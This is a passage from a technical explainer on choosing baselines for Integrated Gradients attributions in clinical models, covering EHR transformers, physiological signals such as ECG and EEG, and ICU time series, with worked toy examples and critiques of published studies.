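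Developers therefore look up the embeddings first and run IG on those. Let $e_j$ be the embedding at position $j$, with $d$ entries, and let $b_j$ be the baseline vector at that position. IG gives each entry an attribution, and the code's attribution is their sum:

$$A_j = \sum_{k=1}^{d} (e_{jk} - b_{jk}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_{jk}}\big(b + \alpha(e - b)\big)\, d\alpha$$

Completeness still holds, so the attributions of all the codes sum to $F(e) - F(b)$.

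Summing over the entries makes sense because a single entry usually has no meaning of its own. If we rotated all the embeddings and adjusted the model's next layer to undo the rotation, every prediction would stay the same. The attributions of the entries would change, but their sum for each code would not.

An invented model with only two codes illustrates the choice of baseline. The common code has the embedding (1, 0) and makes up 80% of recorded events. The rare code has the embedding (0, 2) and makes up the other 20%. The model's output is the sum of all the embedding coordinates in a patient's record, so each common code adds 1 and each rare code adds 2. A patient with one of each scores 3. A baseline with a vector of zeros at both positions scores 0, and the attributions are then 1 for the common code and 2 for the rare one.

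### Zero vectors

In *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026) use zero vectors as the baseline to explain predictions from BERT-LER, a transformer they developed with a dataset of 75 million patients. One of its tasks is to predict whether a patient's controlled asthma will become uncontrolled within a year. The explanation compares the patient's record with one in which a zero vector, which doesn't correspond to any medical code, replaces each event.

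The 2017 argument for zero vectors is that unimportant words tend to have short embeddings. This is less convincing for medical codes. A rare but dangerous diagnosis may also have a short embedding, because the training data contained too few examples to move the embedding far from its starting value.

Zero vectors can also make the attributions numerically inaccurate. Many transformers rescale each vector to a standard size, which turns (0.02, 0) and (1, 0) into the same vector. If the model adds nothing else to the code's embedding before this step, almost all the change in output occurs very close to the zero vector. A sum over 50 evenly spaced points can then miss nearly all of the attribution, or overstate it if one of the points is the zero vector itself. A team can detect this error by checking whether the attributions add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline.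 Starting the path after the rescaling step avoids the problem.

BERT-LER also takes laboratory results as input. It sorts each result into one of ten percentile bands, then adds a vector for the band to the vector for the test. Du and colleagues run IG on the combined vector, so the attribution covers both the result and the fact that somebody ordered the test. The decision to order a test can itself be informative, as with the missing-value flag for lactate.

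A developer could isolate the result by keeping the test's vector in the baseline and replacing only the band's vector with an average. Du and colleagues leave separating the test from its result to future work, but they did train a version of the model without the band vectors. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of patients. Without the bands, the area fell from 0.910 to 0.787 for predicting an anaemia test result, but only from 0.682 to 0.676 for predicting loss of asthma control. The attribution of a laboratory code in the asthma model may therefore mostly reflect that somebody ordered the test.

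Coding practices can also split the credit for one treatment. Albuterol, an asthma inhaler, appears under several prescription and product codes, each with its own attribution. Du and colleagues recommend interpreting these codes together, and adding their attributions gives the drug's total. The top-ranked codes mostly matched known risk factors for asthma attacks, but the researchers did not test whether the attributions reflect how the model behaves. Their results therefore don't show whether zero vectors are a good choice.

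Rao, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality in heart failure*, also use a zero vector as the baseline. Their model, TRisk, uses the records of patients with heart failure to predict death within three years. They developed and tested it with 403,534 patients in England, then averaged the attributions to find which events mattered most. Most diagnoses mattered less the longer ago they occurred, but cancers raised the predicted risk even more than ten years after diagnosis.

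When a code appears several times in a patient's record, Rao and colleagues keep only its highest attribution. Suppose three prescriptions of the same drug have attributions of +0.3, −0.1 and −0.4. The highest value suggests that the drug raises the patient's risk, but the sum, −0.2, suggests that the drug lowers it. Keeping the highest value also favours codes that recur often. If the attributions of ten prescriptions follow a bell curve centred on zero, the highest is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above zero. Summing the attributions avoids this bias and preserves completeness.

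### Padding, unknown codes and empty visits

Developers add padding tokens to patient sequences so that all the sequences in a batch have the same length. A padding token records no clinical event, so it is an obvious choice for representing absence. *BiPETE* (Lee, Haedo-Cruz and colleagues, 2025) uses a sequence of padding tokens as the baseline for a transformer that predicts alcohol and substance use disorders in patients with depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. Models of free text use the same baseline. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) applies it to clinical notes and describes it as "absence of content". *Building a trustworthy AI differential diagnosis application for Crohn's disease* (Lu, Tong and colleagues, 2023) applies it to Chinese endoscopy reports.

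However, a model usually doesn't learn that padding means "nothing happened", because developers normally supply a mask, which marks the padding positions so that the model ignores them. When IG replaces a patient's codes with padding, the developer has to decide what to do with the mask. PyHealth builds the mask from the patient's own codes and keeps it along the whole path, so the model processes the padding vectors as if they were events.

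Padding vectors and zero vectors can be identical. In PyTorch, which PyHealth runs on, an embedding layer with a specified padding token gives that token a vector of zeros and, by default, never updates it. Two papers could then describe their baselines differently but compute the same attributions.

Lee and colleagues' model has a token that may represent absence better. Some visits in their data have no codes, and they mark these with a special token, so the model has learned from real examples how an empty visit relates to risk. With this token as the baseline, the explanation would compare the patient with someone who attended the same visits but had nothing recorded. The match is imperfect because a visit with twelve codes would become twelve copies of the token, while an empty visit in the training data has only one.

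PyHealth's default baseline for codes uses the token for an unknown code, although a comment in one of its examples describes the default as a zero baseline. The explanation therefore compares the patient with someone who had the same number of events, all with unknown codes. This comparison is usable if the training records contained unknown codes. Otherwise, the token's vector may still have its random starting values, which would partly affect the attributions.

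If a developer supplies a different baseline, PyHealth treats it as a list of code numbers. A baseline of zeros is therefore a sequence of padding tokens, whose embeddings may not be zero vectors. An average of several embeddings has no code number, so a developer would have to modify the library to use one as the baseline.

### Age, position and time

A code's effect often depends on when it occurred, and models represent timing in different ways. Lee and colleagues' model receives the order of the visits and the number of days between each visit and the latest one. When they replace the codes with padding, they keep the patient's timing information so that attributions are comparable across records with different lengths and dates. Timing gets no attribution because it is the same in the input and the baseline, although the model still uses it at every point on the path.

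For example, suppose a heart attack code has a score $s$ of 2, and the model multiplies it by a recency weight $r$, which is 1 for an event this month and 0.5 for an event a year ago. A heart attack a year ago adds 1 to the patient's risk score.

| Baseline | Attribution to the code | Attribution to the date |
|---|---|---|
| No heart attack, same date ($s = 0$, $r = 0.5$) | +1 | 0 |
| Same heart attack, this month ($s = 2$, $r = 1$) | 0 | −1 |
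| Both set to zero ($s = 0$, $r = 0$) | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The first row is suited to finding which events raised the patient's risk. The second row shows how much lower the score is because the heart attack was a year ago rather than this month. In the third row, a recency weight of zero stands for an event infinitely long ago, so the date gets positive credit for being more recent than that. This comparison is rarely useful, which is a good reason to hold timing fixed unless someone asks about it.

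BERT-LER treats time and age differently. The number of days since the first event enters the model through the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that determines how strongly each item influences the others. Setting the code vectors to zero therefore leaves the dates unchanged. Age, sex and race are tokens in the sequence, so they become zero vectors in the baseline and receive attributions. An auditor can use those attributions to see how much the model relies on age. To explain the medical events alone, a developer would keep the patient's own demographic tokens in the baseline.

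TRisk represents each event by combining three vectors, one for the code, one for the patient's age at the time and one for the visit's place in the sequence. Rao and colleagues describe their baseline as a zero vector but don't specify whether it also replaces the vectors for age and visit position. If it does, the attribution for a cancer diagnosis includes the effect of the patient's age at diagnosis as well as that of the cancer. A report of an IG explanation should therefore list which parts of the input the baseline replaces.

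### The mean embedding

In *Group-Sparse Manifold-Aware Integrated Gradients for Multimodal Transformers on EHR Trajectories*, Amirahmadi, Etminani and Ohlsson (2026) propose using the mean input embedding over the validation set (the patients set aside for tuning the model) as the baseline. They call it manifold-aware because it is meant to keep the points along the path close to typical sequences.

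In the two-code example, the mean embedding is 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 2) = (0.8, 0.4). Its coordinates sum to 1.2, so a baseline with this vector at both positions has a score of 2.4.

| Baseline vector at each position | Common code | Rare code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros (0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Mean embedding (0.8, 0.4) | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The common code adds 1 to the score but gets an attribution of −0.2, because the average event adds 1.2. The negative value means that the diagnosis adds less risk than a typical entry in a patient's record, but a clinician could easily misread it as a sign that the diagnosis is protective.

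The mean embedding also removes the effect of record length from the attributions, because the baseline has as many events as the patient's record. A patient with ten common codes scores 10 and the baseline scores 12, so the attributions sum to −2. A patient with two rare codes scores only 4, but the baseline scores 2.4, so the attributions sum to +1.6. Sicker patients tend to have longer records, so a model may rely heavily on the number of events. The mean embedding would hide this, whereas with zero vectors the first patient's attributions would sum to 10.

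In this simple model, switching from zeros to the mean lowers every code's attribution by the same 1.2. The ranking of the codes doesn't change, but summaries that depend on signs or ratios can. For example, Lee and colleagues divide a code's average attribution in correctly predicted cases by its average in correctly predicted controls, and drop codes whose two averages have opposite signs. If the averages are 0.3 and 0.1, the ratio is 3. A baseline that lowers both averages by 0.05 raises the ratio to 5, and one that lowers both by 0.2 gives them opposite signs, so the code is dropped.

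The shift also matters for methods that train a model to ignore certain inputs. Lu and colleagues listed phrases that their classifier shouldn't rely on, such as the names of the diseases it was meant to tell apart. They retrained it with a penalty that pushed the attributions of those phrases towards zero. Because their baseline was padding, a zero attribution meant the phrase had no more effect than padding. With a different baseline, the same phrase could have a nonzero attribution. In the two-code model, a code that adds nothing to the score gets zero attribution relative to zero vectors but −1.2 relative to the mean embedding.

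### Several ways to take the mean

"The mean input embedding" can refer to several vectors. Suppose the validation set has only two patients, one with eight common codes and the other with two rare ones. Counting each event equally gives the 80:20 average used above. Averaging within each patient first gives the two patients equal weight. If the calculation includes padding positions, the mean moves towards the padding vector. The last row assumes that half the positions are padding and that the padding vector is zero.

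| What the average counts | Mean embedding | Common code | Rare code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each event equally | (0.8, 0.4) | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Each patient equally | (0.5, 1) | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Each position equally, including padding | (0.4, 0.2) | +0.4 | +1.4 |

The sign of the common code's attribution depends on whether the calculation includes padding, which is easy to include by accident. The "input embedding" may be the code's vector alone, or it may already include vectors for age and position. If it includes them, the baseline averages those too, and each event gets credit for its timing as well as its code. The abstract of Amirahmadi and colleagues' paper doesn't specify these details, so a team using the method would have to settle them.

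### How close the mean is to real codes

An average of embeddings may be far from the embedding of any real code, just as an average of admission times may be far from any real admission time. But in this example, the mean (0.8, 0.4) is closer to both codes than the zero vector is. The mean lies on the line between the codes, 0.45 from the common one and 1.79 from the rare one, while the zero vector is 1 from the common code and 2 from the rare one.

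Starting from the mean also keeps the path closer to real codes. On the way to the common code, the path from the mean is never more than 0.45 from the nearest real code, while the path from zeros gets as far as 1. On the way to the rare code, the greatest distance is 1.12 for the path from the mean and 1.25 for the path from zeros. The mean therefore helps much less for the rare code, and rare diagnoses are often the ones a clinician most wants explained.

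With a realistic vocabulary, the result depends on how the embeddings are arranged. If 1,000 equally common codes have embeddings of length 1, all at right angles to one another, their mean has a length of only 0.03. It is almost the same as the zero vector and offers no advantage over it. If each embedding also contains the same shared vector of length 1, at right angles to the rest, the mean is close to that shared vector. The mean is then about 1 away from each code, while the zero vector is 1.41 away. A developer can measure these distances, as in the earlier check of the path, to find out which case applies.

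A baseline that repeats the mean embedding at every position describes a patient who had the same artificial event at every visit. Even if the mean is close to many codes, this sequence doesn't resemble a real record, which matters because transformers respond to combinations of events.

Drawing the baseline codes from other patients' records, as in Expected Gradients, would avoid artificial events in the baseline. In the two-code model, replacing each position with a randomly drawn event and averaging the attributions gives −0.2 and 0.8 again, because the model is linear. A nonlinear model could give different results. But unlike a column in a table, the third event in one patient's record has no natural counterpart in another's, so the developer has to decide how to pair events and what to do when one record is longer.

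### The evidence for the mean embedding

Amirahmadi and colleagues tested the mean embedding on predicting new cases of heart failure in MIMIC-IV, a dataset of records from a Boston hospital, and on predicting early death in the MDC dataset. They report that it gave higher comprehensiveness (removing the top-ranked codes lowered the model's output more) and lower sufficiency (keeping only those codes preserved more of the output).

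The abstract doesn't give the size of these improvements or name the baselines used for comparison. An improvement over zero vectors, for instance, would be more informative than one over random noise.

The two measures depend on how the explanation ranks the codes. In the two-code model, the zero and mean baselines produce the same ranking, so they would score the same. The reported improvement must come from something the two-code model lacks, such as slopes that change along the path. This fits the researchers' argument that gradients are more meaningful near typical sequences, but doesn't prove it. The scores also don't measure whether the explanation answers a clinician's question. For example, a diagnosis that adds a little risk could be ranked correctly and still have a misleading minus sign.

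*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that IG in general can work on this kind of data. Fan and colleagues used PyHealth to explain three models on each of three MIMIC-IV tasks, with diagnosis codes and laboratory events as inputs, and combined comprehensiveness and sufficiency into one score. IG beat both a random ranking and LIME in all nine combinations of model and task, and beat an approximation of Shapley values in seven. A method designed for transformers, which combines their attention weights with gradients, beat IG in four of the six combinations where it could be used. The study did not vary IG's baseline, so its results don't help to choose one.

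### Changing the spacing along the path

Amirahmadi and colleagues also want shorter explanations, since a long record can give hundreds of codes a small attribution each. Their second method, GS-IG, keeps the straight line from the baseline to the input but changes how the calculation moves along it. At time $t$, which runs from 0 to 1, the point is a fraction

$$\alpha(t) = t^{\theta}$$

of the way to the input. With $\theta = 1$ this is ordinary IG. With $\theta = 2$, the point at $t = 0.5$ is only a quarter of the way along, so evenly spaced times give points that crowd near the baseline.

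For each patient, the method picks the $\theta$ that minimises a group-sparsity norm. If $a_{jk}$ is the attribution to entry $k$ of the embedding at position $j$, this norm is

$$\sum_j \sqrt{\sum_k a_{jk}^2}$$

The norm is the sum of the lengths of the codes' attribution lists. In the two-code example with zero vectors, the lists are (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the norm is 3. Amirahmadi and colleagues report that GS-IG reduced the norm by 9–18%, and that comprehensiveness and sufficiency barely changed when they used the mean embedding.

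It isn't obvious why the norm should change at all. Let $g(\alpha)$ be the model's slope in one entry at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line. By the usual rule for changing variables in an integral,

$$\int_0^1 g\big(\alpha(t)\big)\,\alpha'(t)\,dt = \int_0^1 g(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

where $\alpha'(t) = \theta t^{\theta - 1}$ is the speed of movement along the line. The right-hand side doesn't contain $\theta$. If the calculation includes the factor $\alpha'(t)$, the exact attributions are therefore the same for every $\theta$, and completeness holds. The norm can then change only through the numerical error of using a limited number of points.

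If the calculation leaves out $\alpha'(t)$, the attributions can really change, because slopes in the crowded part of the line count for more. But they no longer have to add up to the difference in output. Suppose a model reads two codes with one-number embeddings, $u$ and $v$, and returns $u + v^2$. Both embeddings are 1 for the patient and 0 in the baseline, so the difference in output is 2. With $\theta = 2$ the results are:

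| Calculation | First code | Second code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact integral with $\alpha'(t)$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ten points with $\alpha'(t)$ | 1 | 0.995 | 1.995 |
| Exact integral without $\alpha'(t)$ | 1 | 0.667 | 1.667 |

Leaving out the factor reduces the norm by 17% by losing a sixth of the total credit. With the factor and only ten points, the norm falls by 0.25%. It is unclear from the abstract which calculation GS-IG uses. A reduction of 9–18% would be surprisingly large for numerical error alone unless the sum used very few points. Users can check by adding up the attributions. Rescaling them to the correct total would restore completeness but also undo any reduction in the norm that came only from shrinking every attribution equally.

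A lower norm doesn't always mean that fewer codes share the credit, either. If three codes have one-number embeddings, attributions of (3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) both have a norm of 3, but the first credits only one code. Reducing every attribution by 15% lowers the norm by 15% but leaves the ranking unchanged, so comprehensiveness and sufficiency stay the same. To test whether explanations became more concise, one could count how many codes are needed to reach, say, 80% of the total size of the attributions.

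### Removing a code instead of replacing it

Unlike a row in a table, a sequence can be shortened, so a developer can delete a diagnosis code and see how the prediction changes. In the two-code model, deleting the common code lowers the score by 1 and deleting the rare code lowers it by 2. These results match the attributions from the zero-vector baseline, not those from the mean-embedding baseline.

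Du and colleagues chose IG over deletion because deletion requires a separate run of the model for each code, and BERT-LER accepts up to 512 tokens. The number of gradient calculations in IG doesn't depend on the length of the record, although each one takes longer on a longer record. A team can combine the two methods with little extra computation by using IG to rank all the codes, then deleting the top five one at a time. If deleting a code with a large positive attribution hardly changes the prediction, either the baseline is misleading or another code carries the same information.

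Medical records often contain several codes that point to the same condition. A patient with diabetes may have a diagnosis code, an insulin prescription and several blood sugar tests, and a model may need only one of these to recognise the disease. Deleting any one then has little effect on the prediction, but deleting all of them could change it a lot, so it is worth deleting related codes together and comparing the change in the prediction with the sum of their attributions.

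If a clinician asks which events in the record raised the patient's risk, a baseline that represents the absence of events is the closest match. If the model has learned a token for empty visits, that token is the best candidate, with the patient's age and dates held fixed. The mean embedding is better for asking which events are more worrying than a typical entry. With either baseline, the explanation is about what the hospital recorded. A missing diabetes code may mean that the patient doesn't have diabetes, or only that nobody entered the code.

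## Baselines for physiological signals

Unlike diagnosis codes, physiological signals consist of numerical measurements that IG can use directly. An electrocardiogram (ECG), for instance, records the heart's voltage hundreds of times a second, and the developer has to choose a baseline value for each measurement. A constant value is the simplest choice, but its meaning depends on the preprocessing. A real recording is more meaningful, but its heartbeats will rarely occur at the same moments as the patient's.

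### What zero stands for

Suppose an ECG ranges from −0.5 to 1.5 mV and averages 0.1 mV. In the original units, zero means no voltage. If the developer rescales the recording to run from 0 to 1, zero means −0.5 mV, the lowest point of the trace, and 0 mV becomes 0.25. After standardisation, zero means the training average, which is 0.1 mV if this recording is typical. If the recorder writes zeros whenever an electrode comes loose, a model trained on its recordings may treat a row of zeros as a loose electrode.

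Even a true zero voltage isn't neutral, because a flat ECG can mean that the heart has stopped. A model that detects cardiac arrest might give that baseline its highest score. A baseline of zeros also gives almost no credit to a missing wave, as with the weak swallows in the manometry recordings.

### Events at different times

Suppose a signal has four moments, (0, 0, 1, 0), and a model outputs the sum of the values. With a baseline of zeros, IG attributes 1 to the third moment and 0 to the others. If the baseline is instead a reference beat, (0, 1, 0, 0), which is the same beat one moment earlier, IG attributes −1 to the second moment and +1 to the third. These attributions sum to zero because the model's output is 1 for both signals. A reader could conclude that one part of the heartbeat lowers the score and another raises it, when the only difference is that the two recordings started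 at different times.

The path has a similar problem. Its midpoint is (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), a low, broad beat that neither heart produced.

Averaging over many reference beats doesn't solve this. The signal averaged over the beat's four possible positions is 0.25 at every moment, which is a flat line again. Higgs and colleagues warn that a mean state that never occurs may be a problematic baseline, and that such states are common when there are many features.

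Shifting the reference beat by one moment makes it identical to the patient's, so every attribution becomes zero. This is correct if the model ignores timing. But if the model returned only the third value, its output would be 1 for the patient and 0 for the unshifted reference, and the shift would hide that difference. Alignment therefore makes sense when the start of the recording is arbitrary. In a test of how long a nerve takes to respond to a stimulus, the delay may be the clinically important result, and alignment would remove it.

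### A resting electrocardiogram as the baseline

Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, reject a baseline of zeros because no physiological condition produces one. Cardiologists compare an ECG with one recorded at rest, so the researchers use an ECG recorded while sitting and align it with the recording they want to explain:

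1. Estimate the length of one heartbeat from the average gap between R peaks, the tall spikes in the sitting ECG.
2. Slide the sitting ECG along one sample at a time, up to one full heartbeat. Samples that drop off one end return at the other.
3. At each position, multiply the two signals moment by moment and add up the products.
4. Keep the position at which this sum has the largest absolute value.

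In the four-moment example, the sum is 1 when the peaks coincide and 0 otherwise, so the method finds the right shift. Taking the absolute value is risky with raw voltages, because a large negative sum means that peaks in one signal line up with dips in the other. Rescaling both signals to between 0 and 1 first avoids this, since the products can't be negative.

A single shift in time can't correct for a difference in heart rate. If a person's heart beats 60 times a minute while sitting and 150 while running, a four-second window contains 4 beats in the sitting baseline and 10 in the running signal. Aligning one pair of peaks aligns only one other pair, so eight of the running beats have no counterpart. Rescaling the baseline in time to match the running heart rate would fix that, but it would also remove heart rate from the explanation.

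Getnet and colleagues recorded 54 people, mostly young adults, during seven two-minute activities: sitting, standing, walking, climbing stairs, descending stairs, skipping and running. A wearable device took 512 samples a second. A neural network identified the activity with 98.5% accuracy from three leads, which measure the heart's voltage from different angles.

To summarise the attributions, the researchers divided each interval between R peaks into four equal parts. The two middle parts roughly contain the T wave, when the ventricles recover from a beat, and the P wave, when the atria activate before the next one. These parts almost always got more credit than the outer two, which contain the QRS complex, the sharp spike of the main contraction. The researchers say this is because exercise changes the P and T waves much more than the QRS complex.

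That is plausible, but the alignment may also contribute to the QRS complex's low attribution. Tall R peaks dominate the sum in step 3, so the method tends to line up the baseline's peaks with the patient's. The difference $x_i - x'_i$ is then small at the peaks, and the QRS complex gets little attribution even if the network depends on it. This explanation applies only when the heart rate is close to its resting value. During running, many of the patient's peaks have no counterpart in the baseline, so low attribution would have to come from small gradients or from positive and negative attributions that cancel.

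The sitting baseline also contains little noise from moving muscles. The lead across the chest picks up the most muscle noise, and it stood out in a separate score that compares pairs of leads. The researchers think the network used that noise. An explanation relative to sitting can therefore attribute the network's output to movement artefacts as well as changes in the heart.

This baseline follows only part of Sundararajan and colleagues' 2017 advice. A network that recognises sitting should give "running" a probability near zero at the baseline, but a sitting ECG still contains plenty of signal. Getnet and colleagues report no comparison with zeros or an unshifted sitting ECG, and no test of whether removing the top-ranked samples changes the prediction. They argue that the baseline matches how cardiologists read an ECG, which is a good reason to use it but not evidence that it describes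 the network more accurately.

### Zeros and noise for the electroencephalogram

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. A resting EEG has no R peak to align, so constant and random baselines are more attractive. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (Šarčević and Frid, 2026) examines a network that detects major depression from two-second segments of 19-channel EEG. The data came from 140 adults, half of them with depression, and the network correctly classified an average of 91% of people outside its training data. Šarčević and Frid ran IG with 100 steps on 4,000 true-positive test samples.

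Their two baselines were zeros, which they describe as complete signal absence, and Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the training data. They had standardised each channel, so zero represented the training average rather than no voltage. The two should be nearly the same here, because a filter had removed frequencies below 0.1 Hz, including any constant voltage.

The noise matches real EEG in amplitude but probably not in frequency. If the researchers drew each value independently, the noise, sampled 200 times a second, has its power spread evenly up to 100 Hz. About 60% of that power lies above 40 Hz, where the filter removed almost everything from the real recordings. Passing the noise through the same filter would make the baseline more realistic.

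Šarčević and Frid report high agreement between baselines, but their paper is inconsistent about which baselines they compared. The methods section describes zeros and noise, while the results section describes zeros and "subject-specific local baselines". They report consistently high values of Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated, and limited variation in the overlap between the top-ranked channels. The values appear only in a chart.

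Agreement about channels is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers averaged absolute attributions over time before ranking the channels, which can hide differences at individual moments. Suppose the model is linear, and the standardised signal and the noise are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Their difference then has a standard deviation of 1.41, so switching from zeros to noise multiplies every channel's average absolute attribution by 1.41 and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the attributions for individual moments have a correlation of only 0.71 between the two baselines.

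Absolute values would also bring back the alignment problem if the baseline were a real EEG. For example, suppose the input is a 10 Hz rhythm with peaks of 1 and −1, and the baseline is the same rhythm 25 milliseconds later. If the model measures the rhythm's strength by adding up the squared values, its output over whole cycles is the same for both signals. The attribution at each moment is $x_i^2 - x_i'^2$, which swings between −1 and +1 and sums to zero. Its average absolute value is 0.64, so the channel would look important even though its rhythm is as strong as the baseline's.

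Rankings differed more between some of the explanation methods. IG had a tau of 0.93 with Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal activations, and 0.89 with a method that shuffles one channel at a time. Deep SHAP's tau with the other methods was only 0.36 to 0.44. Šarčević and Frid attribute this lower agreement to Deep SHAP's basis in Shapley values, but Deep SHAP also used 40 random training segments as baselines. In the climate experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues, the baseline mattered far more than the method. Running IG with the same 40 segments would show how much of the disagreement here comes from the baseline.

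### Vital signs and laboratory series

In intensive care, a monitor may record heart rate every minute, while staff measure lactate only when they have a reason to. Developers often put both on an hourly grid and fill the gaps with the last measured value. Suppose a patient's lactate is 1.5 mmol/L at admission, 3 after two hours and 4 after four hours. The model receives six hourly values, 1.5, 1.5, 3, 3, 4 and 4, and its score rises by 0.1 for each 1 mmol/L increase in any one of them. The table shows the total attribution for each reading, summed over the hours it fills.

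| Baseline | Reading of 1.5 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training mean of 2 at every hour | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Last value, 3, carried forward in place of the newest reading | 0 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Patient's admission value, 1.5, at every hour | 0 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Unit average at the same hour (3, then 2.5, then 2) | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.2 |

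The training mean is the easiest baseline to apply, because after standardisation it is zero at every hour, regardless of when staff took readings. Hours before the first test get zero attribution if the developer fills them with the mean, as in a table of single values. However, a reading that fills a long gap gets a larger attribution than one that fills a short gap. If the lactate reading of 4 had filled ten hours instead of two, its attribution would be +2.0 instead of +0.4. The same can happen with the other baselines, so a chart should show how many hours each reading fills.

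Using the last value carried forward as the baseline shows how the newest result changed the prediction. In the example, this baseline is realistic because it contains the lactate values the model would have received if nobody had repeated the test. But the previous heart rate may be a minute old and the previous lactate a day old, so the explanation may cover a different length of time for each feature. If the model also receives the time since the last test, changing that time in the baseline gives credit to the decision to test as well as to the result.

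The patient's own earlier state is a suitable baseline for questions about deterioration. Abnormalities that haven't changed since then receive no attribution. If lactate has risen since admission and the admission value is the baseline, the path passes through smaller rises in lactate, which are plausible records. However, the developer needs a reading of every feature from around the chosen time. If staff first measured lactate two hours after admission, the baseline value has to come from another source, such as an older record or a population average.

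An average for the same hour accounts for the usual course of treatment. In the example, the unit's average lactate falls over time, so the patient's first reading is better than the average for that hour and the last is worse. Irregular sampling can bias this average. Staff mostly retest patients they are worried about, so an average of only the readings taken at hour four may be too high for the unit as a whole. Averaging the filled grids includes the other patients but mixes in old values. Patients who recover and leave also drop out of the later averages. The developer must decide whether "the same hour" means time since admission, which follows treatment, or time of day, which follows daily rhythms such as changes in body temperature.

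These strengths and weaknesses follow from the formula and from how hospitals collect data; none of the studies in this section compared the four baselines.

Some models avoid the grid by reading each measurement as a separate event, much as other models read diagnosis codes. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adapts IG to such models, using 48-hour stays from two intensive-care datasets. Models that sort values into bands represent each measurement as the sum of vectors for its variable, value and time, much as BERT-LER combines a laboratory test with its result. If the baseline replaces the whole sum with zeros, IG credits the existence of the measurement. If it replaces only the value's vector with the vector for that variable's median, IG credits the result's departure from a typical one. Hours without a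 measurement contain no event, so they get no attribution with either baseline.

Yeo and colleagues tried both and chose the median because it gave more faithful explanations. Their main test of faithfulness replaces a reading with the patient's nearest other reading of the same variable. Like the median baseline, this changes the value but keeps the measurement, so the test probably favours the median.

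### Keeping parts of the patient's series

With a baseline of zeros, every reading along the path shrinks by the same proportion, so the pattern over time keeps its shape. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, argue that IG therefore misses what happens when part of the pattern disappears, and that the shrunken series may be unlike any training data. Their method, temporality-aware IG, keeps random stretches of the series at their real values:

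1. Take a point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from zeros to the patient's series.
2. Choose random segments, each covering consecutive hours of one feature, and restore the patient's real values there.
3. Compute the gradient, ignoring its entries for the restored readings.
4. Repeat with new segments at other values of $\alpha$. For each reading, average the gradients from the steps that didn't restore it, then multiply by the reading's value.

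In symbols, the attribution to reading $i$ is

$$x_i\;\mathbb{E}_M\left[\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\alpha\,(M \odot x) + (1 - M) \odot x\big)\,d\alpha \;\middle|\; M_i = 1\right]$$

where $M$ is 0 for restored readings and 1 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The default settings use 50 segments of 10 to 48 hours. On the researchers' intensive-care grid of 32 features over 48 hours, this leaves about 60% of the entries at their real values at any step.

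The method doesn't satisfy completeness, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge. In the toy score $F = ab$ with $a = 4$ and $b = 3$, IG with a zero baseline gives each measurement 6. If the other measurement keeps its real value half the time, each measurement gets 12 in those cases and 6 in the rest, for an average of 9. The attributions then sum to 18, although the score is 12, so a clinician can't read them as shares of the prediction.

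Jang and colleagues tested the method on tasks that included predicting death in 22,988 intensive-care stays and detecting seizures in one-second EEG segments. They replaced the top-ranked 10% of readings one after another and added up the size of every change in the prediction; a higher total is better.

| Task and replacement value | Ordinary IG | TIMING |
|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care, zeros | 0.549 | 0.597 |
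| Death in intensive care, averages | 0.243 | 0.250 |
| Seizures, zeros | 0.054 | 0.060 |
| Seizures, averages | 0.052 | 0.057 |

The gains are close to the standard errors or smaller. For intensive care, the gain is much larger when the test replaces readings with zeros, the same value that the method uses as its baseline. When the test used averages instead, GradSHAP, a method similar to Expected Gradients, matched TIMING's score of 0.250. In a separate comparison using the top 50 readings and zeros, IG scored 0.342. Restoring scattered readings raised the score to as much as 0.354, and restoring whole segments raised it to 0.366. Keeping segments together therefore accounts for about half of the total gain over IG.

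The researchers also judged whether individual explanations were clinically plausible. In two patients whose deaths the model correctly predicted, lactate stood out, as expected. In patients who survived, the researchers interpreted the attributions to lower blood pressure as a sign of stability, citing research on treatments that lower blood pressure. This interpretation is less convincing in intensive care, where low blood pressure is often a sign of danger.

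The preprocessing fills every missing entry with the same constant. With a baseline of zeros, missing entries get no attribution if that constant is zero, but with any other constant they can receive credit for a value nobody measured. The mathematical definition also allows other baselines, so a developer could use the patient's admission values instead. The explanation would then describe deterioration since admission, and parts of the recent series would stay unchanged along the path from the baseline to the input.

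## Testing a baseline and reporting it with the explanation

Published comparisons rarely show which baseline suits a particular hospital's model, so a team has to run its own checks. Starting with the arithmetic makes sense because an error there affects all later results.

### Numerical error

IG software estimates each integral by averaging the model's slope at a limited number of points. By completeness, the attributions should sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, so any gap is numerical error. In the lactate and pressure example with the all-zero baseline, suppose the software divides the line into equal steps and takes the slope at the end of each step.

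| Steps | Lactate | Pressure | Sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +3.28 | −4.32 | −1.04 | −0.24 |
| 50 | +3.388 | −4.212 | −0.824 | −0.024 |
| Exact | +3.4 | −4.2 | −0.8 | 0 |

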